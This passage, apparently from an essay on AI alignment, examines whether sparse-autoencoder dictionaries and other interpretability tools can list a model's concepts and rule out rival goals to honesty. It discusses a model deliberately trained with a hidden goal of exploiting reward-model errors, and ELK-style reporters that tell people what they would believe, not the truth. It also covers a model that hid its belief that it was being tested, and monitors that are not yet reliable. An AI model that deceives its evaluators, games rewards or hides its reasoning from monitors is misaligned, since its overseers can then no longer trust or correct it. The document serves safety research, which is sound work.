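Templeton and colleagues, who built the 34-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, found that it doesn't list every concept the model has. The calculations in the last section assumed that it did. When asked, the model could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of individual streets in many of them, but the researchers found dictionary entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept's entry, they mentioned the concept in a prompt, took the five entries that responded most strongly at the last token, had the model explain what each one responds to, and asked a person whether any explanation specifically concerned that concept.

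Someone could therefore search the whole dictionary for a goal about a particular borough and find nothing, even though the model knows the place well. This was the case in 2024, and researchers have since learned a good deal about why dictionaries have such gaps. Some causes are easier to fix than others.

### Why rare concepts drop out

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder sets each entry's strength f, which can't be negative, and the decoder holds the directions. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average over many tokens of

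‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

Here x is the network's activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the total strength in use.

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to the activity whenever it comes up, and the existing entries capture none of it. Without an entry of its own, it costs a² in squared error each time. With an entry at strength f, it costs (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. The entry therefore saves (a − λ/2)² per occurrence, as long as a is more than λ/2. If the concept comes up on a share p of tokens, the average saving per token is

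p(a − λ/2)².

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training tends to use them where they reduce the loss most, which favors dividing a common concept more finely over adding a rare one. If a = 10 and λ = 2, an entry for a new concept reduces the loss by 81 each time the concept occurs. For a concept that occurs on one token in ten million, the average reduction is 0.0000081 per token. Replacing an existing entry for a common concept with two more precise ones might reduce the loss by only 1 per occurrence, but if that concept occurs on one token in a thousand, the average reduction is 0.001 per token, over 100 times as much.

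The formula also leaves out what the network does with a concept. Even if a rare concept determines how the model acts whenever it comes up, the formula gives it no more value than an equally rare piece of trivia.

Templeton and colleagues found the predicted pattern. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had entries, and those that appeared rarely did not. A dictionary's live entries are those that became active at least once in a large sample. In all three of their dictionaries, the chance that a concept had an entry passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live entries, so this frequency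 was roughly once in 12 million tokens.

By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take around a billion live entries, or 83 times as many. Computation grows with the number of entries multiplied by the amount of training data, and Templeton and colleagues expect that the data will need to grow in proportion to the entries. If so, the larger dictionary would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

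They trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Claude's pretraining data, so they couldn't tell how much of the effect comes from the model representing rare concepts less clearly. Unclear representation can't easily explain the missing boroughs, since the model knew them in detail. The choice of text is also a problem for finding goals, because a concept such as "training is over" could be rare in ordinary text and still strongly affect how a scheming model behaves. Training the dictionary on records of the model at work would help capture the concepts the model uses there, but not those it uses only in situations it hasn't yet been in.

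### Activity that the dictionary fails to rebuild

The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activity unexplained. Researchers can test how much this matters by replacing the activity in one layer with its reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best dictionaries of the time, this replacement usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed true but that prediction errors are hard to convert accurately into computation.

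A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well and still miss most of its concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They made some directions far more common than others, as seems to be true in real networks, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this activity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones.

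A dictionary can explain most of the variance with a small part of the vocabulary, because explained variance mostly measures how much of the common activity the dictionary covers. With the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of the directions account for about 55% of all occurrences. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 out of 3,200. So sparse autoencoders can work very well under favourable conditions, but a researcher can't tell from the reconstruction alone whether the conditions were favourable.

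Some reconstruction error comes from the encoder rather than from missing concepts, because the encoder has to estimate every strength in a single step and often does so poorly. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, kept the directions of trained dictionaries fixed and calculated the best strengths for each input separately. In one of their easier artificial settings, this raised the explained variance of a standard sparse autoencoder from 66% to 89%. Recalculating the strengths helped much less when the directions were wrong. The unexplained 35% of Claude's activity could therefore come partly from concepts the dictionary lacks and partly from poor estimates of concepts it has.

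### Dictionaries that differ between random seeds

If a dictionary listed the concepts a model has, training a second one on the same activity should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with dictionaries that differed only in their random initial weights. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the AI Optimists essay against the goal slot.) They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted an entry as shared if the pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries, and two of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

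The share of entries found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the others, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some of these unshared entries seemed sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. Its closest match in a second dictionary had a similarity of about 0.10, so anyone with only the second dictionary would probably not have found it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

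*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), reports higher agreement between dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. Their dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that smaller dictionaries agree more. They also used a looser standard for a match, which ignored the encoder.

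The unstable entries also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of entries from the reconstruction and found that removing stable entries did much more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable entries are active less often. Many of the unstable entries were about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable entries. This is fairly reassuring for anyone looking for a concept like "honesty", which is more like the stable kind. However, these tests measure the average effect on ordinary text, and a concept that matters only in unusual situations would also have a small average effect.

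With more training, the share of unstable entries fell at first and then settled at around 8%, even after ten billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more. A standard one, trained with the penalty on total strength described above, had only 0.3% unstable entries, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK with a similar number of active entries. In the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered more of the true directions than the other methods tested, so choosing the method whose dictionaries agree best with each other could mean accepting a less complete dictionary.

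Two newer methods avoid some of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained about as much variance. Choi and colleagues changed the training itself. They calculated the best strengths for each input before every update to the directions, and penalised entries that are active together and nearly alike. On four small vision and language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six existing types of autoencoder but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The strengths were also 13.3% more consistent than those of the best existing type. The method takes more computation to train, and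 they haven't tried it on models with billions of weights.

In Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, where they knew the true directions, dictionaries that agreed with each other were usually closer to those directions (correlation 0.90). Agreement is therefore good evidence about the entries a dictionary has, but much weaker evidence that the dictionary is complete, because every dictionary can miss a rare concept for the same reason.

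### Entries that split as the dictionary grows

The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude had one entry for San Francisco. The next had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The larger dictionaries also contained some new concepts. For example, both had a group of entries about earthquakes, with nothing similar nearby in the smallest.

How many entries a concept splits into depends on the method used to build the dictionary as well as the dictionary's size. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. With their method, one entry for golden retrievers corresponded to six entries in a dictionary four times as large, covering things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two standard types of autoencoder kept a single, nearly identical entry at both sizes. The model was the same throughout, so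 there seems to be no correct number of golden retriever concepts in it.

This makes the counts in the last section less meaningful. A goal that points at San Francisco takes 20 bits to specify in the dictionary of about a million entries. If the only way to specify it in the largest dictionary is to pick all eleven of the narrower entries, it takes about 250 bits, even though the goal and the length of the model's own pointer haven't changed. A search through single entries would find the goal in the smaller dictionary but miss it in the largest. Someone could group similar entries before searching, but would then have to decide how similar entries must be to belong together.

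Splitting can also leave gaps in what the general entries cover. Paulo and Belrose describe a known problem in which an entry for "starts with the letter L" may not activate on the word "lion" because a more specific entry for "lion" activates instead. Similarly, an entry for deception might not activate on a kind of deception that has its own entry, so a researcher who watched only the general entry would miss it.

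### Concepts that are not single directions

All of this assumes that a concept is a direction in the network's activity, which may be false for some concepts. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points around a circle in a plane. A dictionary could rebuild every point from seven directions, one for each day, or from four directions at right angles, or from many other sets. None of these directions stands for "day of the week", and no set is more correct than the others. Paulo and Belrose suggest that dictionaries with different seeds might differ partly because they divide up features like this differently. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and co-authors that concepts with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of entries, so we should expect some disagreement between seeds.

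Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the space in every dictionary. That region had about 59% to 65% of the available effective dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable entries. The researchers then built an artificial example with 80 ordinary directions and another 20 that all lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the first 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but each of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they were just as real. The researchers don't claim that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

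A goal could point at something in such a region. The dictionary would then have no single entry for the concept the goal uses, and editing any one entry would only partly change that concept. Searching for shared regions as well as shared entries would help, but a region is harder to interpret than an entry because there may be no one kind of text that activates it.

### Readable entries in a network that has learned nothing

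A dictionary can also contain entries that don't match any concept the model has. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated descriptions of the entries could still get high scores, because a random network's activity depends on its input, so an entry can respond reliably to certain words and be described accurately. But almost no entries were stable across seeds. Comparing seeds therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, while the usual test of whether people can understand an entry did not.

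Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control on the trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They left the models unchanged and made part of the dictionary random. In one version, they froze the directions at their random starting values. In another, they let the directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, they froze the encoder's random weights and trained only the directions and each entry's activation threshold. If the standard tests measure whether a dictionary has found real features, these dictionaries should do much worse than fully trained ones.

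| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a known concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are surprisingly small. This could mean that trained dictionaries find little of what is in the model, or that the tests are too easy.

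The agreement between seeds favours the second reading, at least for stable entries, because random directions would be unlikely to reappear. But a good score on these tests is not enough to show that any particular entry reflects something in the model.

Switching off an entry on a specific prompt also helps show what it does. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked whether he feels sad or happy. They then switched off each active entry one at a time. Of the two with the largest effect on the answer "sad", one responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of grief. The most active entries were less informative about how the model reached its answer.

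### Searching for a planted goal

Finding one particular goal may be possible even with an incomplete dictionary. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. They first taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it seems to have learned something like "do whatever reward models rate highly". That goal is a pointer by description, and a list of the behaviours rewarded in training would have missed part of it.

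Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit it, and searches of the model's training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and didn't find the goal.

This is the best evidence that a dictionary can help to find a real goal, but the successful teams also had other tools, so it doesn't isolate the dictionary's contribution. The goal was also unusually easy to look for because the model was trained on many documents about errors in reward models, so the relevant concepts were common in its training data. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might not contain such documents. And the teams had to find one goal that the model was already acting on, which is much easier than listing every goal it could have.

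An auditor may not need a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons directly. In one image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the model's design raised the interpretable share to at least 99%.

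If Cammarata is right, the network already has a fixed set of parts, its neurons, and the choice of seed for a dictionary no longer matters. But a list of neurons still wouldn't be a list of concepts. Shone and Dunlap report that facts are spread over many neurons, so a goal could point at a concept that no single neuron represents.

### Translating activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that trained researchers have to interpret what tools like sparse autoencoders produce. Its method replaces the list of entries with ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description of a piece of internal activity, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the rebuilt activity as close to the original as possible, so the description has to carry a lot of information about the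 original.

Since the description is free text, it can combine concepts and mention one too rare to have a dictionary entry. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed these findings with independent methods. This bears on the problem of a scheming model that recognises tests of its goals. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with these descriptions and could succeed even without the model's training data.

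The main weakness is that training rewards an accurate reconstruction, not a true description. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so an auditor should check a recurring theme another way before relying on it. It also warns against rewarding a model for activity that reads as harmless, since the model could learn to produce such activity regardless of what it was going to do.

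Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. These tools show what is active at a given moment. To list everything the model could represent, someone would have to run them on inputs that bring out every concept, including concepts that may appear only in situations nobody has thought of.

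Few researchers now seem to be aiming for a complete list. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to detect particular problems as they happen. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

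*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more hopeful about complete lists. It argues that a capable agent's planner must be able to use any concept in its world model, so all the concepts should be stored in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole world model at once, without finding features one by one. The essay acknowledges mixed evidence from current models. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it talked about the tower as though it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. This suggests that the model's parts don't all share a single store of facts, though the essay predicts that more capable systems will be better organised.

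### Finding an entry and failing to find one

If a dictionary entry for deception reappears across seeds and changes the model's answers in the expected way, that is good evidence that the model represents deception. But any model trained on a wide range of text will represent deception, along with power, revenge and most other things that a dangerous goal might involve. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into such entries, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. An entry shows that a goal could point at the concept, but not that any goal does. The persona features in GPT-4o were informative because of how they responded to fine-tuning and steering, not because they appeared in the dictionary.

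Failing to find an entry is even weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain concept, and that the dictionary has entries for 60% of the model's concepts of this kind, as with the London boroughs. If a search finds no entry, the probability that the model has the concept falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If the dictionary covers only 8% of such concepts, as in the harder artificial tests, the probability falls only to 48%. This calculation assumes that the dictionary has no entries for concepts the model lacks. Such false entries would make a search less informative whether or not it found an entry.

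A researcher can make a failed search more informative by first measuring how many known concepts of similar rarity the dictionary contains. Searching several dictionaries would also help, but only somewhat, because they tend to miss the same rare concepts. Even a perfect search for single entries would miss goals that combine several entries. A goal involving New York City, for example, might combine "large city that isn't a capital" with "in New York state". The search would also miss concepts that the model forms later.

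## Which rival goals the bound leaves standing

If researchers solved these problems and had a complete, correctly labelled list of a model's concepts, the vocabulary bound would exclude any goal that needs a concept the model lacks. A CoinRun agent, for example, can't be running to the end of the level to please its developers, because it has no concept of a developer. But a language model trained on much of the internet has some concept of almost anything a person could name, so the bound excludes far fewer goals for it.

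If developers trained a language model to answer honestly, a list of the model's concepts would fail to rule out at least three groups of rival goals. Some point at listed concepts close to honesty, such as "what raters judge honest" or "reward". Others point at a source of instructions, such as "whatever this document asks", and get their content from it while the model runs. A third group depends on concepts that the model will form only after someone has made the list.

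### A diamond and a camera

The best-known discussion of neighbouring goals is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera will show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. The developers therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

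Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people, which is when the developers most need the truth. A perfect list of concepts would contain both "where the diamond is" and "where a person would think the diamond is", so it wouldn't rule out either reporter.

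A preference for simplicity might not favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to store how a few human concepts relate to the predictor's. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's depends only on how people think. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even working out how many people are in a room takes a long translation. With a large enough predictor, the simulator would be simpler.

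Current language models may not fit either description. They already represent both people's beliefs and ordinary objects, so each reporter might need only a short pointer. The two pointers would then differ in length by a few bits, as in Carlsmith's database of concepts, and we don't know which would be shorter.

Christiano and colleagues consider several other things that training could penalise, and describe how a human simulator might still win in each case.

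| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Human-style reasoning may be cheaper than translating from a huge predictor |
| Relying on the predictor's final results | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the whole video | After a robber tampers with the camera, it may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether there will be one |
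| Working with many different predictors | A translation depends on the details of one predictor | It could recognise the right predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | True answers are consistent without extra effort | It could aim to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |

Another idea, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers are more variable or harder to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

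In these deliberately worst-case arguments, Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, however unlikely that case is. The arguments therefore show that none of these penalties rules out human simulators, but not that human simulators are the usual result.

### Which neighbour training selects

Errors in the training labels favour the human simulator over an honest model, because only the simulator reproduces them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, then every agent that performs as well as possible in all conditions is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. An honest agent can't be optimal because it loses reward wherever the evaluator is predictably wrong.

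A fairly small number of errors could matter more than any difference in pointer length. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong in a predictable way. An honest model gives each of these wrong labels a probability of 1%, while a simulator gives it 99%. Each error favours the simulator by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Together the errors favour it by about 660 bits, compared with Carlsmith's generous estimate of 50 bits for a whole pointer.

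Removing the errors would remove this evidence without providing any evidence for honesty. The paper's second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If training doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another, it may still produce the simulator. For example, a model could learn to label code from an engineer's judgments, all of them correct. Its goal could be to say whether the code works or to say what the engineer would think, and the two goals would lead to different labels only for code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

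Real training doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because it is more likely to produce some equally capable agents than others. The result therefore shows that good feedback can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would produce a simulator. The first theorem is also limited in practice because it covers only agents that are optimal in every situation. A real model might never learn an evaluator's mistakes if they are rare or follow a complicated pattern.

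Recent evidence from language models is mostly indirect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses many responses from a model to infer what it believes about a case, then asks it directly for a probability. For the best models, this answer accounts for over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. For weaker models, it accounts for much less. The result for the best models is encouraging because it means they mostly state the beliefs their other responses reflect. But a model that followed human opinion in everything it did would produce the same result, because the paper infers the belief from the model's own outputs.

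*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the gap between direct translators and human simulators as empirical as well as theoretical. Part of its evidence is that researchers can find truth-related directions in a model's activity without labelled examples. This shows that a model may contain information it doesn't report, but it doesn't show which goal training selected. The paper proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and prompting it in deployment to answer for an ideal evaluator. This might work well, but the model could learn to treat "an ideal evaluator" as something like the best evaluator seen in training, and both goals would again fit the same training data.

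Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, which was also a neighbour of this kind. Because they gave the model this goal deliberately, we can't infer how often such a goal would arise by accident.

A more direct test would use questions that most people get wrong but whose answers the tester knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would fail, but one that simulates a much more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would pass. So such a test can rule out some human simulators, but not one that knows everything the tester knows.

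### Goals that get their content from a text

Suppose every training prompt contained a document of rules, and the rules always required honesty. "Be honest" and "follow the document's rules" would then fit the training data equally well. The second goal is a pointer by description, made from concepts that would certainly be on the list of concepts the model has. But that list would be the same whether the next document required honesty or flattery, so it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model would do.

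Text that a model reads at run time can affect its behaviour about as strongly as a trained change to the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to the small language model Gemma-3-4B. They froze the model's weights and trained only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Each training example asked for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by an answer of the desired kind, such as a flattering or very short one.

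Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what each new word meant, and had a stronger model turn its replies into an English instruction. Across seven kinds of answer, the new word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the English instruction used in its place closed 83%. These are ways of answering and not really goals, but the comparison suggests that a paragraph in a prompt can produce most of the change in behaviour that training did.

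A limit on pointer length doesn't help here, because the content isn't in the weights. Even a paragraph of 100 words, each chosen from a list of 1,024, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many meaningful ones for anyone to check.

Developers can test for such goals fairly easily when they control the text, by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too. This is harder when the text is a web page, a message from another AI or a note the model wrote to itself earlier in a long task. In these cases, reading the model's activity as it works would probably be more useful than any list of concepts made beforehand.

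The source needn't be a text, either. One of Hewitt and colleagues' new words meant an answer more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing worked examples. Gemini's probabilities define this concept, but Gemma has no access to them, so it presumably learned features of style that correlate with them. Someone who inspected Gemma's concepts might find those features but would have trouble guessing what they stood for.

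### New concepts in chess

A list of concepts can also go out of date. The clearest evidence that a network can form concepts people don't have comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts it learned late in training. They compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 rating points apart, using only positions where the two preferred different moves.

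AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. To test whether each direction represented something useful, they tried to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero using example positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They eliminated 27.1% of the rest because they could describe those directions about as well using activity from human games as using activity from AlphaZero's own games.

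Four top grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied its solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, and correct answers rose from about 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. There was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier, so this isn't strong evidence about how much they learned, but it suggests that people can understand at least some of these concepts after seeing examples.

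It is harder to say how new the concepts are. One involves moving a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, so that a queen sacrifice works several moves later. Schut and colleagues note that human players already provoke weaknesses this way, and that the new element may be the planned sacrifice. The concept was also closely related to familiar ones such as space and recapturing pieces. An earlier list of concepts might therefore have contained most of the parts, but not the combination AlphaZero came to use.

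AlphaZero's overall goal didn't change, because its developers built winning into both its training and its search. The new concepts only gave it new ways to win. So the chess results are good evidence that a network's vocabulary can grow in ways its developers wouldn't predict, but they aren't evidence that its goals would change too. If goals are pointers, though, further training could attach a goal to a new concept as easily as to an old one.

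Making a new list after each stage of training would help with this, but some concepts form while a model is running. The models that Matsutani and colleagues tested built a map of a hidden grid from the prompt alone, and no earlier list could have included that grid. Similarly, a model that spent days on a research problem might define a new quantity, find it useful, and start trying to increase it for its own sake. Its goal could refer to the quantity by a description such as "the quantity I defined this morning".

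### What a new word can add

Most of the evidence from experiments with new words suggests that the words select concepts the model already has, rather than give it new ones. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. Each word had 4,096 trained numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for the LoRA updates they also tested.

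The word for short answers reduced the average length from 303 words to 53, close to the 41 words of the training examples. When Park and colleagues asked for synonyms, the model offered "brief" and "succinct" for this word, and "childlike" and "simple" for the word for children's answers. The word for children's answers closed 69% of the gap, compared with 60% for LoRA and 86% for including the original English instructions. The comparison with LoRA isn't very informative, because Park and colleagues didn't look for the best LoRA settings and some of the LoRA models repeated themselves endlessly.

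Because the rest of the network stays fixed, a new word can only produce activity the network could already produce. New words are therefore a good way to find out what a vocabulary can express, but not how training would extend it. Combining words can still have surprising effects. When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both short and suitable for children, the suitability score fell from 69% of the gap to 23%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained three words together, including on requests that combined them. So even with a complete list of a model's concepts, we might not be able to predict what it would do with a goal made from two of them.

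### When the picture of the world changes

Adding a concept leaves the old ones in place, but a better model of the world can replace them. In de Blanc's example of an agent that discovers a fifth position in its four-position corridor, the goal of standing at the right-hand end survives intact, but other goals would not. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, de Blanc's method would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of 0.503, because it matches the middle position about equally with the old second and third positions. The agent would then have some reason, without further training, to stand in a place it had no concept of before.

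A list of the agent's concepts made before the discovery would not have included this new goal. Someone might still have predicted it if they had known what the agent would discover and how it would translate its goals. Similarly, de Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible world models and translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on. This would help with changes the programmers expect, but not with a world model outside the family.

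Goals about what the agent observes avoid this problem. De Blanc notes that an agent's possible sequences of inputs stay the same when its picture of the world changes, so a goal defined by a reward signal needs no translation. He rejects this solution because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent might manipulate it. But his observation suggests a risk for a model with several competing goals, since a change in its world model could make "honesty" ambiguous while leaving "get a high score" clear, and the score goal might then gain influence. This is speculative, and a capable model might also find new ambiguities in what counts as its score.

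We don't know how often such changes will happen in practice. Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI will replace our whole picture of the physical world with a tidy alternative. They are more worried about messy differences, where parts of a model's thinking don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* omits this problem by assuming that the agent and the developers use the same variables.

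Old concepts can also leave questions about a new kind of case unanswered. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into premodern people's world model at all. We could learn something about what they valued from a complete list of their concepts, but we would still have to guess what they would want done with a technology they couldn't describe.

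### Why hydrogen is an unlikely goal

So far, every concept on the list has counted as an equally serious candidate. If training strongly favored simple goals, a researcher could rank the concepts by pointer length and test only those with the shortest pointers. But in Carlsmith's hydrogen example, the simplest goal has nothing to do with training, and he doubts that training would produce it.

He notes that such predictions fit especially badly with the common comparison between AI training and evolution. Human goals differ from reproductive success, but most of them, such as food, sex, status and safety, are obviously connected to it. Hardly anyone wants as much hydrogen as possible, a goal with no such connection.

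He also gives a reason to doubt that a general preference for simplicity applies to goals. Simple theories tend to do well because many patterns in the world are simple, which could explain why successful training methods favour simple functions. But unless there are objective facts about what to value, there is no true goal for a simple guess to match. A preference for simple goals would then have to be a side effect of how training works, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

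A concept's role in training presumably also affects whether it becomes a goal. Suppose the chance that a concept becomes the goal is proportional to how often it is active during training. If "honesty" is active on one token in a thousand and "hydrogen" on one in ten million, honesty is 10,000 times as likely to become the goal. Real training won't follow this rule exactly, but even a much weaker relationship would let researchers ignore most of a dictionary with tens of millions of entries.

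Taking relevance to training into account rules out many distant rivals to honesty but leaves the ones closest to it, which were already the hardest to tell apart from it. When people train a model by rating its answers, "what raters judge honest" and "reward" are about as relevant to training as honesty is.

Researchers also can't judge relevance from the training data alone. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice, the feature that mattered most was one for quotations from morally questionable characters, even though the data contained things like car advice. Recording which concepts become active inside the model during training would work better, but it would still miss a goal that formed earlier and was rarely active, such as one from a previous stage of training.

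### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists face a similar problem when they accept a theory because the alternatives have failed. That reasoning is only reliable if the true theory was among the ones they considered. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that it often wasn't. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. Charles Darwin, for example, thought parts of the body shed particles that pass to offspring. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same line of inherited material.

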